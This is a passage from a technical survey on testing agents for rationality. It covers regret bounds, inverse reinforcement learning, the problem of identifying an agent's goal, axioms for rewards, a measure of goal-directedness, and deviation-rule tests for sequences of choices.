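The first two terms cover the change of environment. $W_0$ is the Wasserstein distance for the starting states, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance for the transitions. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. The other terms cover generalisation. $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the possible value functions can fit random noise. The constants $L_s$, $L_p$ and $L_\Pi$ limit how sharply values and state distributions can change.

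The bound is a weak certificate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so regret cannot exceed $H$. With 40 steps and 95% confidence, the last term alone is larger than 40 until about 230,000 episodes of training. The third term doesn't shrink with training. With two actions it is about $2.35\,L_\Pi H$, so the bound is useless whenever $L_\Pi$ is above 0.43. The proof also assumes that states from different episodes are independent, although in practice each episode influences the policy used in later ones.

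The experiments test the direction of the effects, not the size of the bound. Qian and colleagues trained agents on two small standard tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking, in versions that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, then deployed them in the normal versions. The gap grew with the rate of random actions in training, as predicted. Penalising large network weights, which should reduce complexity, cut the gap from 35.3 to 15.1 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. This second result is less convincing than it looks, because the five runs varied widely and, in Taxi, a penalty 10,000 times weaker cut the gap almost as much, to 16.2.

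If the true value function $Q^*$ is hidden, Qian and colleagues replace it with the agent's own estimate and add $2H\epsilon$ to the bound, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in that estimate. Risk measured with the estimate does not show whether the estimate is wrong. For example, an agent that always opens the left door because it overestimates the value of doing so has a measured risk of zero, although its regret is 1/2 when it could have used a reliable sign. This mistake enters the bound only through $\epsilon$, and bounding $\epsilon$ requires information about the true values.

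The definitions also assume that the agent sees the state. In the corridor with the 80% sign, the state includes the correct door, so an agent that follows the sign has a risk of 0.2 even though it is optimal. A tester can fix this by replacing states with belief states. An agent that has forgotten what the sign said would then have a risk of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even if no policy available to it could do better. Qian and colleagues deliberately chose an objective standard, and acknowledge that others define rationality relative to limited information. For a forgetful agent, their measure combines losses from bad choices and bad memory.

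### Environments that no one has modelled

The Markov chain and the upper bounds all require the environment's probabilities. A tester who knows them only roughly can work with a set of possible models. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does this for fully observed environments, and certifies a policy's loss by subtracting its worst value over the set from the best value attainable in any model. The result can't be smaller than the best value in the most favourable model minus the best value that a policy can guarantee across all of them. In the corridor, if the sign's reliability is between 70% and 90%, following it is optimal in every model, but the same calculation gives a regret bound of 0.2. Comparing the agent with the best policy within the same model gives a tighter bound.

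Language model agents often work on websites or in large software projects for which there isn't even a set of models. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite-state machines from the recorded runs of such agents and uses them to predict next steps and failures. These machines are useful for monitoring, but the recorded runs don't show what would have happened after actions the agent never took, so a tester can't use them to calculate what another policy would earn.

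Running the agent gives an estimate of its value, with or without a model, as long as the tester can score the results. But no number of runs provides the upper bound. An environment might contain a combination lock that releases a large reward after one sequence of forty two-way choices. There are about a trillion such sequences, so a tester who has tried a few thousand cannot rule out the lock.

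The tester can still compare the agent with a list of alternative policies. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, about 1,700 runs of each policy are enough to estimate the values of the agent and 100 alternatives, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. The resulting certificate bounds the agent's regret relative to that list, but a better policy may exist outside it.

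## If the goal is unknown, does any behaviour count as rational?

A tester who doesn't know the agent's goal can check only whether its behaviour is rationalisable, meaning optimal for some goal. If any goal is allowed, all behaviour is rationalisable, because a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal.

A less obvious reward singles out one policy by paying 1 whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses this construction for deterministic policies. If the policy responds to the history, the reward must depend on the history too. The policy earns the maximum reward at every step, and any other policy earns less if it reaches a situation where it acts differently.

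Policies that randomise are harder to explain this way, because an agent with perfect recall has no reason to randomise except between actions that are exactly tied. But the tester can still suppose that the agent saw something missing from the record. Economists who infer preferences from choices routinely assume that the decision maker sees more than the observer does, so a deterministic policy can look random to the observer (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

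### Restrictions that give the question content

The reward in a POMDP normally depends only on the hidden state and the action, not on the history. This restriction has a consequence that a tester can check.

Let $Q(b, k, a)$ be the expected total reward if the agent has belief $b$ and $k$ steps left, takes action $a$, and acts optimally afterwards. The rest of the history doesn't affect this value. Suppose an agent with perfect recall reaches the same belief with the same time left after two different histories, and takes action $a$ after one and $a'$ after the other. If its policy is optimal, then $Q(b,k,a) \geq Q(b,k,a')$ and $Q(b,k,a') \geq Q(b,k,a)$, so the two actions have equal expected total reward.

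For example, suppose the corridor has three signs, each independently right 80% of the time, and a prize behind one of the doors. The agent remembers all three readings but always opens the door that the first sign indicated.

| Readings | Belief that the prize is on the left | Door the agent opens |
|---|---|---|
| left, left, right | 0.8 | left |
| right, left, left | 0.8 | right |
| left, right, right | 0.2 | left |
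| right, right, left | 0.2 | right |

Let $d_L$ be how much more the agent gets from the left door than from the right one when the prize is on the left, and $d_R$ how much more it gets from the right door when the prize is on the right. The doors must have equal expected value when the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the prize being on the left, so $0.8\,d_L = 0.2\,d_R$. They must also have equal expected value when that probability is 0.2, so $0.2\,d_L = 0.8\,d_R$. Both equations hold only if $d_L = d_R = 0$. The agent is therefore rational only if it doesn't care which door it opens, wherever the prize is.

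For this case to fail the test, the tester must also require a strict preference somewhere among the agent's choices. Requiring only that the reward not be constant is too weak. For example, a reward of 1 whenever the prize is on the left, whatever the agent does, varies with the prize's location but makes every policy optimal.

The result also depends on what counts as part of the hidden state. If the tester's model includes the first sign's reading in the state, a reward for obeying the first sign is allowed again. Armstrong and Mindermann extend their results to POMDPs in the same way, by encoding the whole history in the state.

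Another restriction is to require one reward to explain behaviour in several environments. An agent that always opens the door without the prize may dislike the prize. But suppose the agent pulls a lever that delivers the prize in another room. If the reward depends only on whether the agent gets the prize, no strict preference fits both choices. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible transition probabilities would identify the reward, except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects choices. A tester with only a few environments can narrow down the possible rewards but may not identify a single one.

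### Finding the rewards that fit a controller

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains observed behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011) extended it to POMDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. They assume that the tester knows the environment's probabilities and that the agent follows an optimal policy, given either as recorded runs or as a finite-state controller.

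Let $V(n,s)$ be the controller's expected discounted reward from memory node $n$ and state $s$. The agent could instead take some action $a$ once and move to node $m(z)$ after each observation $z$, then follow the controller as before. If the controller is optimal, no such change helps at any belief $b$ that the agent can hold in node $n$:

$$\sum_s b(s)V(n,s) \;\geq\; \sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',z} T(s' \mid s,a)\,O(z \mid s',a)\,V(m(z),s')\Big],$$

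where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The values $V$ are linear in the unknown reward $R$, so each condition is a linear inequality and standard software can search for solutions.

The number of inequalities can be very large. Heaven/Hell, one of Choi and Kim's test problems, has four actions and eleven observations, and its optimal controller has 18 nodes, which gives $4 \times 18^{11}$, or about 260 trillion, combinations of an action and next nodes. They reduced these to 3,260 by changing the next node for only one observation at a time, and then found a reward in about six seconds.

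Choi and Kim's inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for a reward to make the controller optimal. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time Problems* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) explains that they compare the controller with only finitely many policies, while a POMDP has infinitely many. The reward $R = 0$ also always satisfies the inequalities, so a tester can reject a controller only by showing that every solution leaves the agent indifferent.

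Many rewards usually satisfy even the full set of optimality conditions. In the corridor with one sign that is right 80% of the time, following the sign is optimal if $0.8\,d_L \geq 0.2\,d_R$ and $0.8\,d_R \geq 0.2\,d_L$. If the agent follows the sign and is not indifferent, we can infer only that it cares about both doors and that neither matters more than four times as much as the other. For example, an agent that values the prize three times as much on the right as on the left would still follow the sign.

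Choi and Kim choose among possible rewards by favouring those that make the controller beat its alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero for most states and actions. These preferences come from the method, so the selected reward need not be the agent's own. On four of five test problems, the optimal policy for the selected reward did as well as the original policy under the true reward. On the fifth, Rock Sample, the two policies were equally good under the selected reward, but their values under the true reward differed by 13.42.

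How close two reward functions are numerically is also a poor guide to whether they produce the same policy. In their version of the Tiger problem, the reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Lowering the safe door's reward to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Raising the reward for listening to 3.05 is a slightly smaller change overall, but it alters the policy and lowers its value under the true reward from 1.93 to 1.02.

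### Separating goals from planning

So far the tester has assumed that the agent is optimal and has tried to infer its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The tester observes only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner may make different mistakes in each.

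An unknown goal is a serious problem for a certificate because the same policy can count as making no mistakes or as making one at every step. A policy is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for following it. But the same policy also results from an agent that has the opposite reward function and a planner that always picks the worst action. For example, an agent that always opens the door without the prize may be skilfully avoiding the prize, or it may want the prize and always choose the wrong door.

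Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can also output the policy $\pi$ with a few extra instructions, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. A program that outputs a zero reward and a planner that follows $\pi$ regardless of reward is close to that minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones because it has to specify human biases in detail.

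One reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. The history of the universe also has a degenerate explanation, in which the only law of nature is a list of everything that happens. A long description of someone's goals and biases may still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't solve the problem of opposite rewards. A tester can exclude perverse planners by assumption, but can't derive that assumption from the behaviour. Another reply is that many agents, including people, may have no separate planner and reward. A tester can still predict what such an agent will do, but the question of whether it is rational may have no single answer.

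Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that testers need what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The most common one is that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. If an agent opens one door four times as often as the other, $\beta$ times the difference in value is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The ratio determines only this product, so a large difference in value with a small $\beta$ would produce the same behaviour as a small difference with a large $\beta$. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the perverse planner.

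Such assumptions can be good enough in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred a reward from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. But a detour modelled as a preference for scenery could also be a habitual mistake.

The assumption about the planner can also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that every realistic model of how goals produce behaviour will contain some error. Even with a correct model, behaviour may reveal too little about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is generally true of agents that discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek,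 Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is still learning. It assumes either that the agent's average regret shrinks to zero or that the agent converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy, and proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and impossibility results for others.

### Choosing the memory as well

An agent may also act on a wrong model of its environment. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) calls an agent "rational but not optimal" when it does what would be best if its mistaken model were true. The paper's method infers the reward and the model together. It first trains a network to act well for every combination of rewards and models in a chosen family, then searches for the combination that makes the observed actions most likely. In a firefly-catching task, it recovered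 the true parameters of simulated agents. The method works because the family has only a few adjustable parameters and every agent in it updates its beliefs, at least approximately, from all its observations.

A tester who can choose what to assume about the agent's memory, as well as its goal, can count more behaviour as rational. For example, an agent might always open the left door even though a reliable sign shows which door has the prize. The tester can still call this rational by assuming that the agent wants the prize but remembers nothing.

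The choice to obey the first of three signs is easier to justify if the agent has imperfect recall. With perfect recall, the agent was rational only if it was indifferent between the doors. If it remembers only the first reading, following that reading is the best it can do, and it finds the prize 80% of the time. An agent that remembered all three readings and followed the majority would find it 89.6% of the time. The same behaviour therefore fits both an indifferent agent that remembers everything and an agent that wants the prize but forgets two of the signs.

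If the goal is fixed, forgetting can't make every behaviour rational. When the prize is behind the left door 60% of the time, an agent that remembers nothing should open the left door, so always opening the right door is irrational. But if the tester can assume any goal and any memory, any behaviour can count as rational. The tester therefore needs separate evidence about what the agent remembers.

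### Axioms on preferences

A tester can ask which preferences a reward can represent instead of choosing a form for the reward. Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when it holds, starting with an agent's preferences between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions.

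They first impose the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two distributions, though it may be indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third distribution doesn't change which one it prefers.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

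Preferences that satisfy these axioms are equivalent to maximising the expectation of some utility $u$ over whole histories. The reward for a step is then how much that step raises $u$. That amount can depend on everything that happened before, so the four axioms still allow a reward for following any given deterministic policy.

A fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Let $t$ be a single step, meaning an observation and an action, and let $A$ and $B$ be two possible continuations. Given the other axioms, the fifth requires that

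$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink the difference between two continuations or erase it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove, with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean, that the five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, with a reward $r$ that depends only on the current step.

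A preference for obeying the first of the three signs violates the fifth axiom. Consider two continuations that have the same later readings but end at different doors, one at the left and the other at the right. The agent prefers the left door if the first sign pointed left and the right door if it pointed right, so changing the first step reverses its preference between the continuations.

Some sensible goals violate the axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it aims to maximise its average total minus a large enough multiple of the variance, it chooses whichever number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. A tester who required the same action whenever the belief and time left are the same would reject this agent. Adding the first number to the state solves the problem, but a tester who adds whatever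 is needed to explain each policy is again asking whether any goal at all could explain it.

Applying the axioms also requires deciding whose observations count. Bowling and colleagues require the reward to be computable from what the agent observes if the goal is the agent's own, but a designer's goal may depend on things that only the designer sees. Only a designer's reward can therefore include a prize that the agent never learns it has won. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) avoids the issue by assuming that the agent sees the full state. It adds an axiom that past events can't change preferences about the future, and shows that some optimal policy then depends only on the current state.

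These axioms can't be checked directly from one policy, because they concern preferences among many distributions, including some the environment can't produce. Even complete knowledge of the preferences doesn't determine a unique reward function. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that one must also decide how rewards combine over time, and that different reward values can represent the same preferences.

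### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, of a policy $\pi$ is the score of whichever of these policies, $\pi^*$, predicts it best:

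$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\ln \pi^*(D \mid \text{what the agent observes}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and $|D|$ is the number of actions available at each. In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move probability 0.8, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always moves away from it, because the measure counts consistent failure as evidence of a goal too.

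If the goal is unknown, the tester takes the highest score over a set of possible goals. If that set is too broad, the triviality problem returns. An agent that always opens the left door, despite seeing a reliable sign, scores 0 if its goal may depend only on whether it gets the prize, but 0.69 if the goal may depend on which door it opens. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over variables other than the agent's own actions, and warn that scoring a language model on goals about its own text would reveal little.

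The score also depends on what the tester thinks the agent observes and remembers. Suppose the earlier agent, which obeys the first of three signs, has the prize as its goal. If only the first reading reaches its decision, its policy is uniquely optimal and it scores 0.69. If all three readings reach its decision, the best prediction is that it will follow the majority most of the time, and it scores only about 0.31.

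MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because an easier task provides less evidence that success was deliberate. When the goal was unknown, the score stayed high, since the agent still appeared to be aiming for the nearest squares. The definition covers partial observation, but their algorithms handle only agents that see the full state. The algorithms also require running other policies in the environment, as well as observing the agent's own policy.

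## Can actions be judged without knowing what the agent saw?

A tester may know an agent's goal exactly but not what the agent saw. For example, the owner of an automated trading agent can read its trades and profits but may have no record of the news it acted on. In some tasks, a tester who allows for any possible information can't rule out any behavior as irrational. *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) describes a result of Shmaya and Yariv (2016) about an agent that repeatedly reports which state of the world it thinks most likely. Whatever it reports, some stream of signals would lead a Bayesian to give the same reports.

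Other tasks do allow a test. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, Henrique de Oliveira and Rohit Lamba work out which sequences of actions no information could justify. Their agent acts $T$ times. First, a state of the world $\omega$ is drawn at random from a finite set, with prior probabilities $p$. Before each action the agent receives a signal, which may depend on the state and earlier signals, but not on the agent's earlier actions. After the last action it gets a payoff $u(a, \omega)$, which can depend in any way on the state and the whole sequence of actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$.

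The tester knows $u$ and observes $a$, but knows neither the prior nor the signals. A sequence of actions is rationalisable if an optimal policy plays it with positive probability for at least one prior and one signal process.

### A CEO who pulls back

In de Oliveira and Lamba's first example, a CEO is considering a project that needs two rounds of investment, each costing 1. The project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. The CEO can stay out, invest once and pull back, or invest twice.

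| | Stay out | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling back looks foolish, because staying out would have been better by 1 in either state. De Oliveira and Lamba call such a sequence *apparently dominated* because some other sequence, or a lottery over sequences, does strictly better in every state. But suppose the CEO initially thinks conditions are good with probability 3/4 and expects to learn the truth after the first round. Investing is then worth 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 1 = 1.25, because pulling back after bad news limits the loss to 1. The sequence is therefore rationalisable.

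Apparent dominance is necessary for rejecting a sequence, but not sufficient. A sequence that is not apparently dominated is the best choice under some fixed belief, so an agent that held this belief and learned nothing more could rationally choose it.

A critic might advise the CEO not to invest if she is going to pull back. She can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know at the first round what she will do at the second. De Oliveira and Lamba define a *deviation rule* $D$ to describe advice that an agent can follow. The rule takes the sequence of actions that the agent's policy would produce and replaces it with another, possibly at random. Write $D(b \mid a)$ for the probability that it replaces $a$ with $b$. The rule must be *adapted*, meaning that the first $t$ replacement actions depend only on the first $t$ original ones. Formally, for every $t$, the sum

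$$\sum_{b_{t+1}, \dots, b_T} D(b_1, \dots, b_T \mid a_1, \dots, a_T)$$

must not change with $a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T$.

A rule that stops the CEO from making the first investment when she would have pulled back must therefore also stop her when she would have invested twice. "Never invest" gains her 1 whenever she would have pulled back, but loses her 2 whenever she would have completed a good project. "Always invest twice" loses her 1 whenever she would have pulled back from a bad project.

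A sequence $a$ is *truly dominated* if some deviation rule satisfies both of these conditions:

$$u(D(a), \omega) > u(a, \omega) \quad \text{for every state } \omega,$$

$$u(D(b), \omega) \geq u(b, \omega) \quad \text{for every sequence } b \text{ and every state } \omega,$$

where $u(D(a), \omega)$ is the expected payoff after the replacement. The rule has to improve on the observed sequence in every state and do no harm to any other sequence the agent might have played. De Oliveira and Lamba's first theorem is that a sequence fails to be rationalisable exactly when it is truly dominated.

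### A firm that waits

In the second example, a firm bets on one of two technologies. The better one pays 5 and the other pays 3. The firm can also wait and bet in the second period, but this multiplies its payoff by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\delta = 0.7$, so the firm gets at most 3.5 by waiting. An immediate bet on one technology guarantees only 3, so it does not rule out waiting. But tossing a coin to choose between the two immediate bets gives an expected payoff of 4, whichever technology is better. The rule "if you are about to wait, toss a coin and bet now" is adapted because it depends only on the first action, and it leaves immediate bets unchanged. It truly dominates waiting whenever $4 > 5\delta$, so waiting is not rationalisable if $\delta < 4/5$.

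Waiting is rationalisable when $\delta$ is at least 4/5. A firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn before the second period which technology is better gets $5\delta$ by waiting, which is then at least 4. A tester who doesn't know $\delta$ but assumes the firm is rational can infer from its waiting that $\delta$ is at least 4/5.

The tester doesn't need to know the agent's exact attitude to risk either. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a rationalisable sequence of actions stays rationalisable if the agent becomes more risk-averse. So a sequence that fails the test for one utility function also fails for every less risk-averse one.

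### Why a single rule is enough

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Whatever signals the agent receives, it could work out what its policy prescribes and then apply the deviation rule. If the rule dominates $a$, doing this never lowers the agent's expected utility and raises it whenever the policy would have produced $a$, so a policy that sometimes plays $a$ is not optimal.

The other direction is harder. If $a$ is not rationalisable, there is a better policy for each prior and signal process, but it may differ each time. De Oliveira and Lamba have to show that one deviation rule works for every prior and signal process.

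They first simplify the signals. Each signal can be replaced with a recommendation to take the action that the agent would have taken on receiving it. If the agent's policy was optimal with the original signals, obeying the recommendations is also optimal, because they contain no information that the signals lacked. The tester then only has to consider joint distributions $\gamma(b, \omega)$ of recommended sequences and states, and the agent's alternatives to obeying are exactly the deviation rules. The expected gain from a rule is

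$$G(\gamma, D) = \sum_{b, \omega} \gamma(b, \omega)\,\big[u(D(b), \omega) - u(b, \omega)\big].$$

If $a$ is not rationalisable, then for every $\gamma$ that gives $a$ positive probability, some $D$ makes $G$ positive. Since $G$ is linear in $\gamma$ and in $D$, an argument like the minimax theorem for zero-sum games reverses the order, so that one $D$ makes $G$ positive for every such $\gamma$. (The standard minimax theorem doesn't apply directly, because the set of distributions that give $a$ positive probability isn't closed. De Oliveira and Lamba prove a version that does.)

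This $D$ dominates $a$. A positive $G$ gives the first condition when $\gamma$ puts all its weight on $a$ and one state, and the second when $\gamma$ puts nearly all its weight on another sequence $b$. With only one action, the theorem reduces to the Wald–Pearce lemma, a standard result in game theory. By that lemma, an action is never a best response exactly when some mixture of other actions strictly dominates it.

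### Testing a population

A single CEO who invests and then pulls back may be acting rationally. But if every CEO in a large population did this, they could not all be rational, because they would have done better by never investing. De Oliveira and Lamba's second and third theorems cover data on many agents or many runs of one agent. In each case, the tester can reject the data exactly when a suitable deviation rule exists.

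| What the tester observes | The data fail if some deviation rule $D$ gives |
|---|---|
| One sequence of actions (Theorem 1) | a gain on that sequence in every state, and no loss on any sequence in any state |
| How often each sequence occurs in each state (Theorem 2) | a positive average gain |
| How often each sequence occurs, but not the states (Theorem 3) | a positive average gain, even if each sequence always occurs in the state where $D$ does worst |

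Suppose a share $g$ of CEOs pull back and the rest invest twice. "Never invest" gains 1 for each CEO who pulls back and, in the worst case, loses 2 for each of the others. The average gain is at least $g - 2(1-g) = 3g - 2$, which is positive when $g$ is above 2/3, so any share above 2/3 is not rationalisable.

CEOs can be rational even if exactly 2/3 of them invest and then pull back. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and the CEOs learn nothing before the first round. Afterwards, two thirds of those facing good conditions get good news, and everyone else gets bad news. After bad news, the probability of good conditions is 1/4, so the expected payoff from continuing is 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as from pulling back. The expected payoff from investing at the start is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as from staying out. The CEOs are indifferent at both points, so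 they can rationally invest and then pull back if they get bad news, as two thirds of them do.

The same method limits how often rational agents can appear to commit the sunk-cost fallacy. Suppose an employee earns 3 for finishing a job, and each round of effort costs 2. An easy job takes one round and a hard one takes two. Putting in two rounds always loses 1 overall, yet up to half of all employees could rationally do so. They start because the job might be easy, and when they find out it is hard, they spend another 2 to earn 3.

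In the firm's problem, the largest rationalisable share of firms that wait and then bet on one particular technology is $3 - 2/\delta$, or about 78% at $\delta = 0.9$. All firms can rationally wait if each starts with even odds and expects to learn the answer, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as the limit on all waiting.

Observing the states makes the test stricter. Suppose half the CEOs pull back and half invest twice, which is consistent with the limit of 2/3. If the records show that only 60% of the completed projects had good conditions, completing was worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. The average CEO then got 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3 and would have done better by never investing.

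The gain of 0.3 is also a lower bound on regret if the frequencies are accurate and the agent could have followed the rule. The second and third theorems can therefore show both that a policy is irrational and at least how much it loses. They can't bound regret from above. A CEO who ignores valuable signals may pass, because her choices would be optimal if she had never received them.

Both population theorems assume that different agents receive independent signals. If all the CEOs were investing in the same market and read the same discouraging report after the first round, they could all rationally pull back. But the agents can have different kinds of information, because any mixture of rationalisable distributions is itself rationalisable.

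### Computing the test

The tester can search for a deviation rule by linear programming, because adaptedness and the dominance conditions are linear in the probabilities $D(b \mid a)$. For a single sequence $a$, the program maximises a number $k$ subject to

$$\sum_{c} [u(c, \omega) - u(a, \omega)]\, D(c \mid a) \geq k \quad \text{for every } \omega,$$

$$\sum_{c} [u(c, \omega) - u(b, \omega)]\, D(c \mid b) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and } \omega.$$

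The sequence is truly dominated exactly when the maximum $k$ is positive, and in that case the solution includes a rule that dominates it. The programs for populations maximise the average gain instead.

The program grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions per step, ten steps give 1,024 sequences and about a million entries in $D$. Forty steps give about $10^{12}$ sequences and $10^{24}$ entries, too many to write down. Some problems have structure that makes the search much shorter. De Oliveira and Lamba report that in stopping problems with two actions per period, only $T$ deviation rules can matter for a single sequence.

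A tester can also skip the full search, because one deviation rule is enough to reject a sequence and one signal process is enough to show that it is rationalisable. In both main examples, a person can find these by hand.

### When actions affect what the agent learns

The agent in De Oliveira and Lamba's test can't influence its signals, so it has no reason to experiment. Agents in POMDPs often have reason to experiment, for instance by listening at the doors in the Tiger problem. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the test to signals that depend on past actions.

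In one example, an agent chooses left, centre or right twice. In one state, centre gives a payoff of 1 each time, and in the other, right does. Left always gives 0. Suppose the agent plays left and then centre. If its actions can't affect its signals, it could have tossed a coin between centre and right at the first step and still played centre at the second. That would have raised its expected payoff by 1/2 in either state, so playing left and then centre is truly dominated.

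But playing left might reveal the state, and the agent would then earn 1 for certain at the second step. If the two states are equally likely and the agent has no other information, guessing at both steps also earns 1 on average, so left is tied for optimal. With a third step, left is strictly better, because it earns 2 while guessing three times earns 1.5 on average.

The coin toss no longer dominates because an agent that deviates may lose information it would have used later. Makris and Renou therefore define a sequence of actions as *surely dominated* if some deviation plan improves on it in every state, whatever recommendations the agent receives after first deviating, and never makes any other sequence worse. They prove that a sequence is rationalisable in this wider sense exactly when it is not surely dominated.

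Every surely dominated sequence is also truly dominated, but not vice versa, so this test rejects fewer sequences. Waiting with $\delta$ below 4/5 still fails the test, because an immediate bet ends the problem and leaves no later information to lose. In 2025, de Oliveira and Lamba called the corresponding extension of their population theorems an open question.

### When the utilities are unknown too

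A tester who doesn't know the agents' utilities can still reject some behaviour by comparing agents that share the same information. Deb and Renou consider several agents that repeatedly choose between $x$ and $y$, where $x is better in one state and $y$ is better in the other. The agents have the same prior and see the same signals, so at time $t$ they all assign the same probability $p_t$ to the state where $x$ is better. They may differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake, so agent $i$ chooses $x$ when $p_t$ is above its own threshold $u_i$.

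Suppose agent $i$ chooses $x$ at time 1 and $y$ at time 2, so $p_1 > u_i > p_2$, while agent $j$ chooses $y$ and then $x$, so $p_1 < u_j < p_2$. The shared belief can't be both higher and lower at time 1 than at time 2. Deb and Renou prove that their model excludes only this pattern. They require choices to be strictly optimal, since otherwise a constant belief that left every agent indifferent would explain any choices.

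Deb and Renou apply the result to two employers who read the same six job applications, three from men and three from women. The first employer invites one man whom the second rejects, and the second invites one woman whom the first rejects. Neither employer is consistently stricter, so shared beliefs with fixed thresholds cannot explain their decisions on all six applications. The decisions on men can be rationalised separately if the second employer has the higher threshold, and those on women if the first does. Deb and Renou treat this as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination.

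The test doesn't show whether the agents use Bayes' rule, because agents that share any changing belief can pass it, however they arrived at that belief. It also becomes weaker as the assumptions are relaxed:

- If an agent may prefer the option that doesn't match the state, two agents fail only if they produce all four combinations of choices over time.
- If the agents agree on which state each piece of news favours but not on how strongly, and the state never changes, they fail only if they swap sides between one period and the next. If the state can change, they always pass.
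- If the agents can have any private signals at all, they always pass.

### How a forgetful agent fails

All three tests assume that the agent has perfect recall. De Oliveira and Lamba let the agent's strategy depend on all its past signals and actions, and Makris and Renou state the assumption explicitly. An agent without perfect recall can fail these tests even if its policy is the best one it can follow.

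Suppose an absentminded agent faces the same information set twice, chooses Left or Right each time, and earns 1 only if its two actions differ. If it plays Left with probability $q$ each time, it earns $2q(1-q)$ on average. This is highest at $q = 1/2$, so its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, which earns 1/2 on average. With this policy, it plays Left twice in a quarter of its runs.

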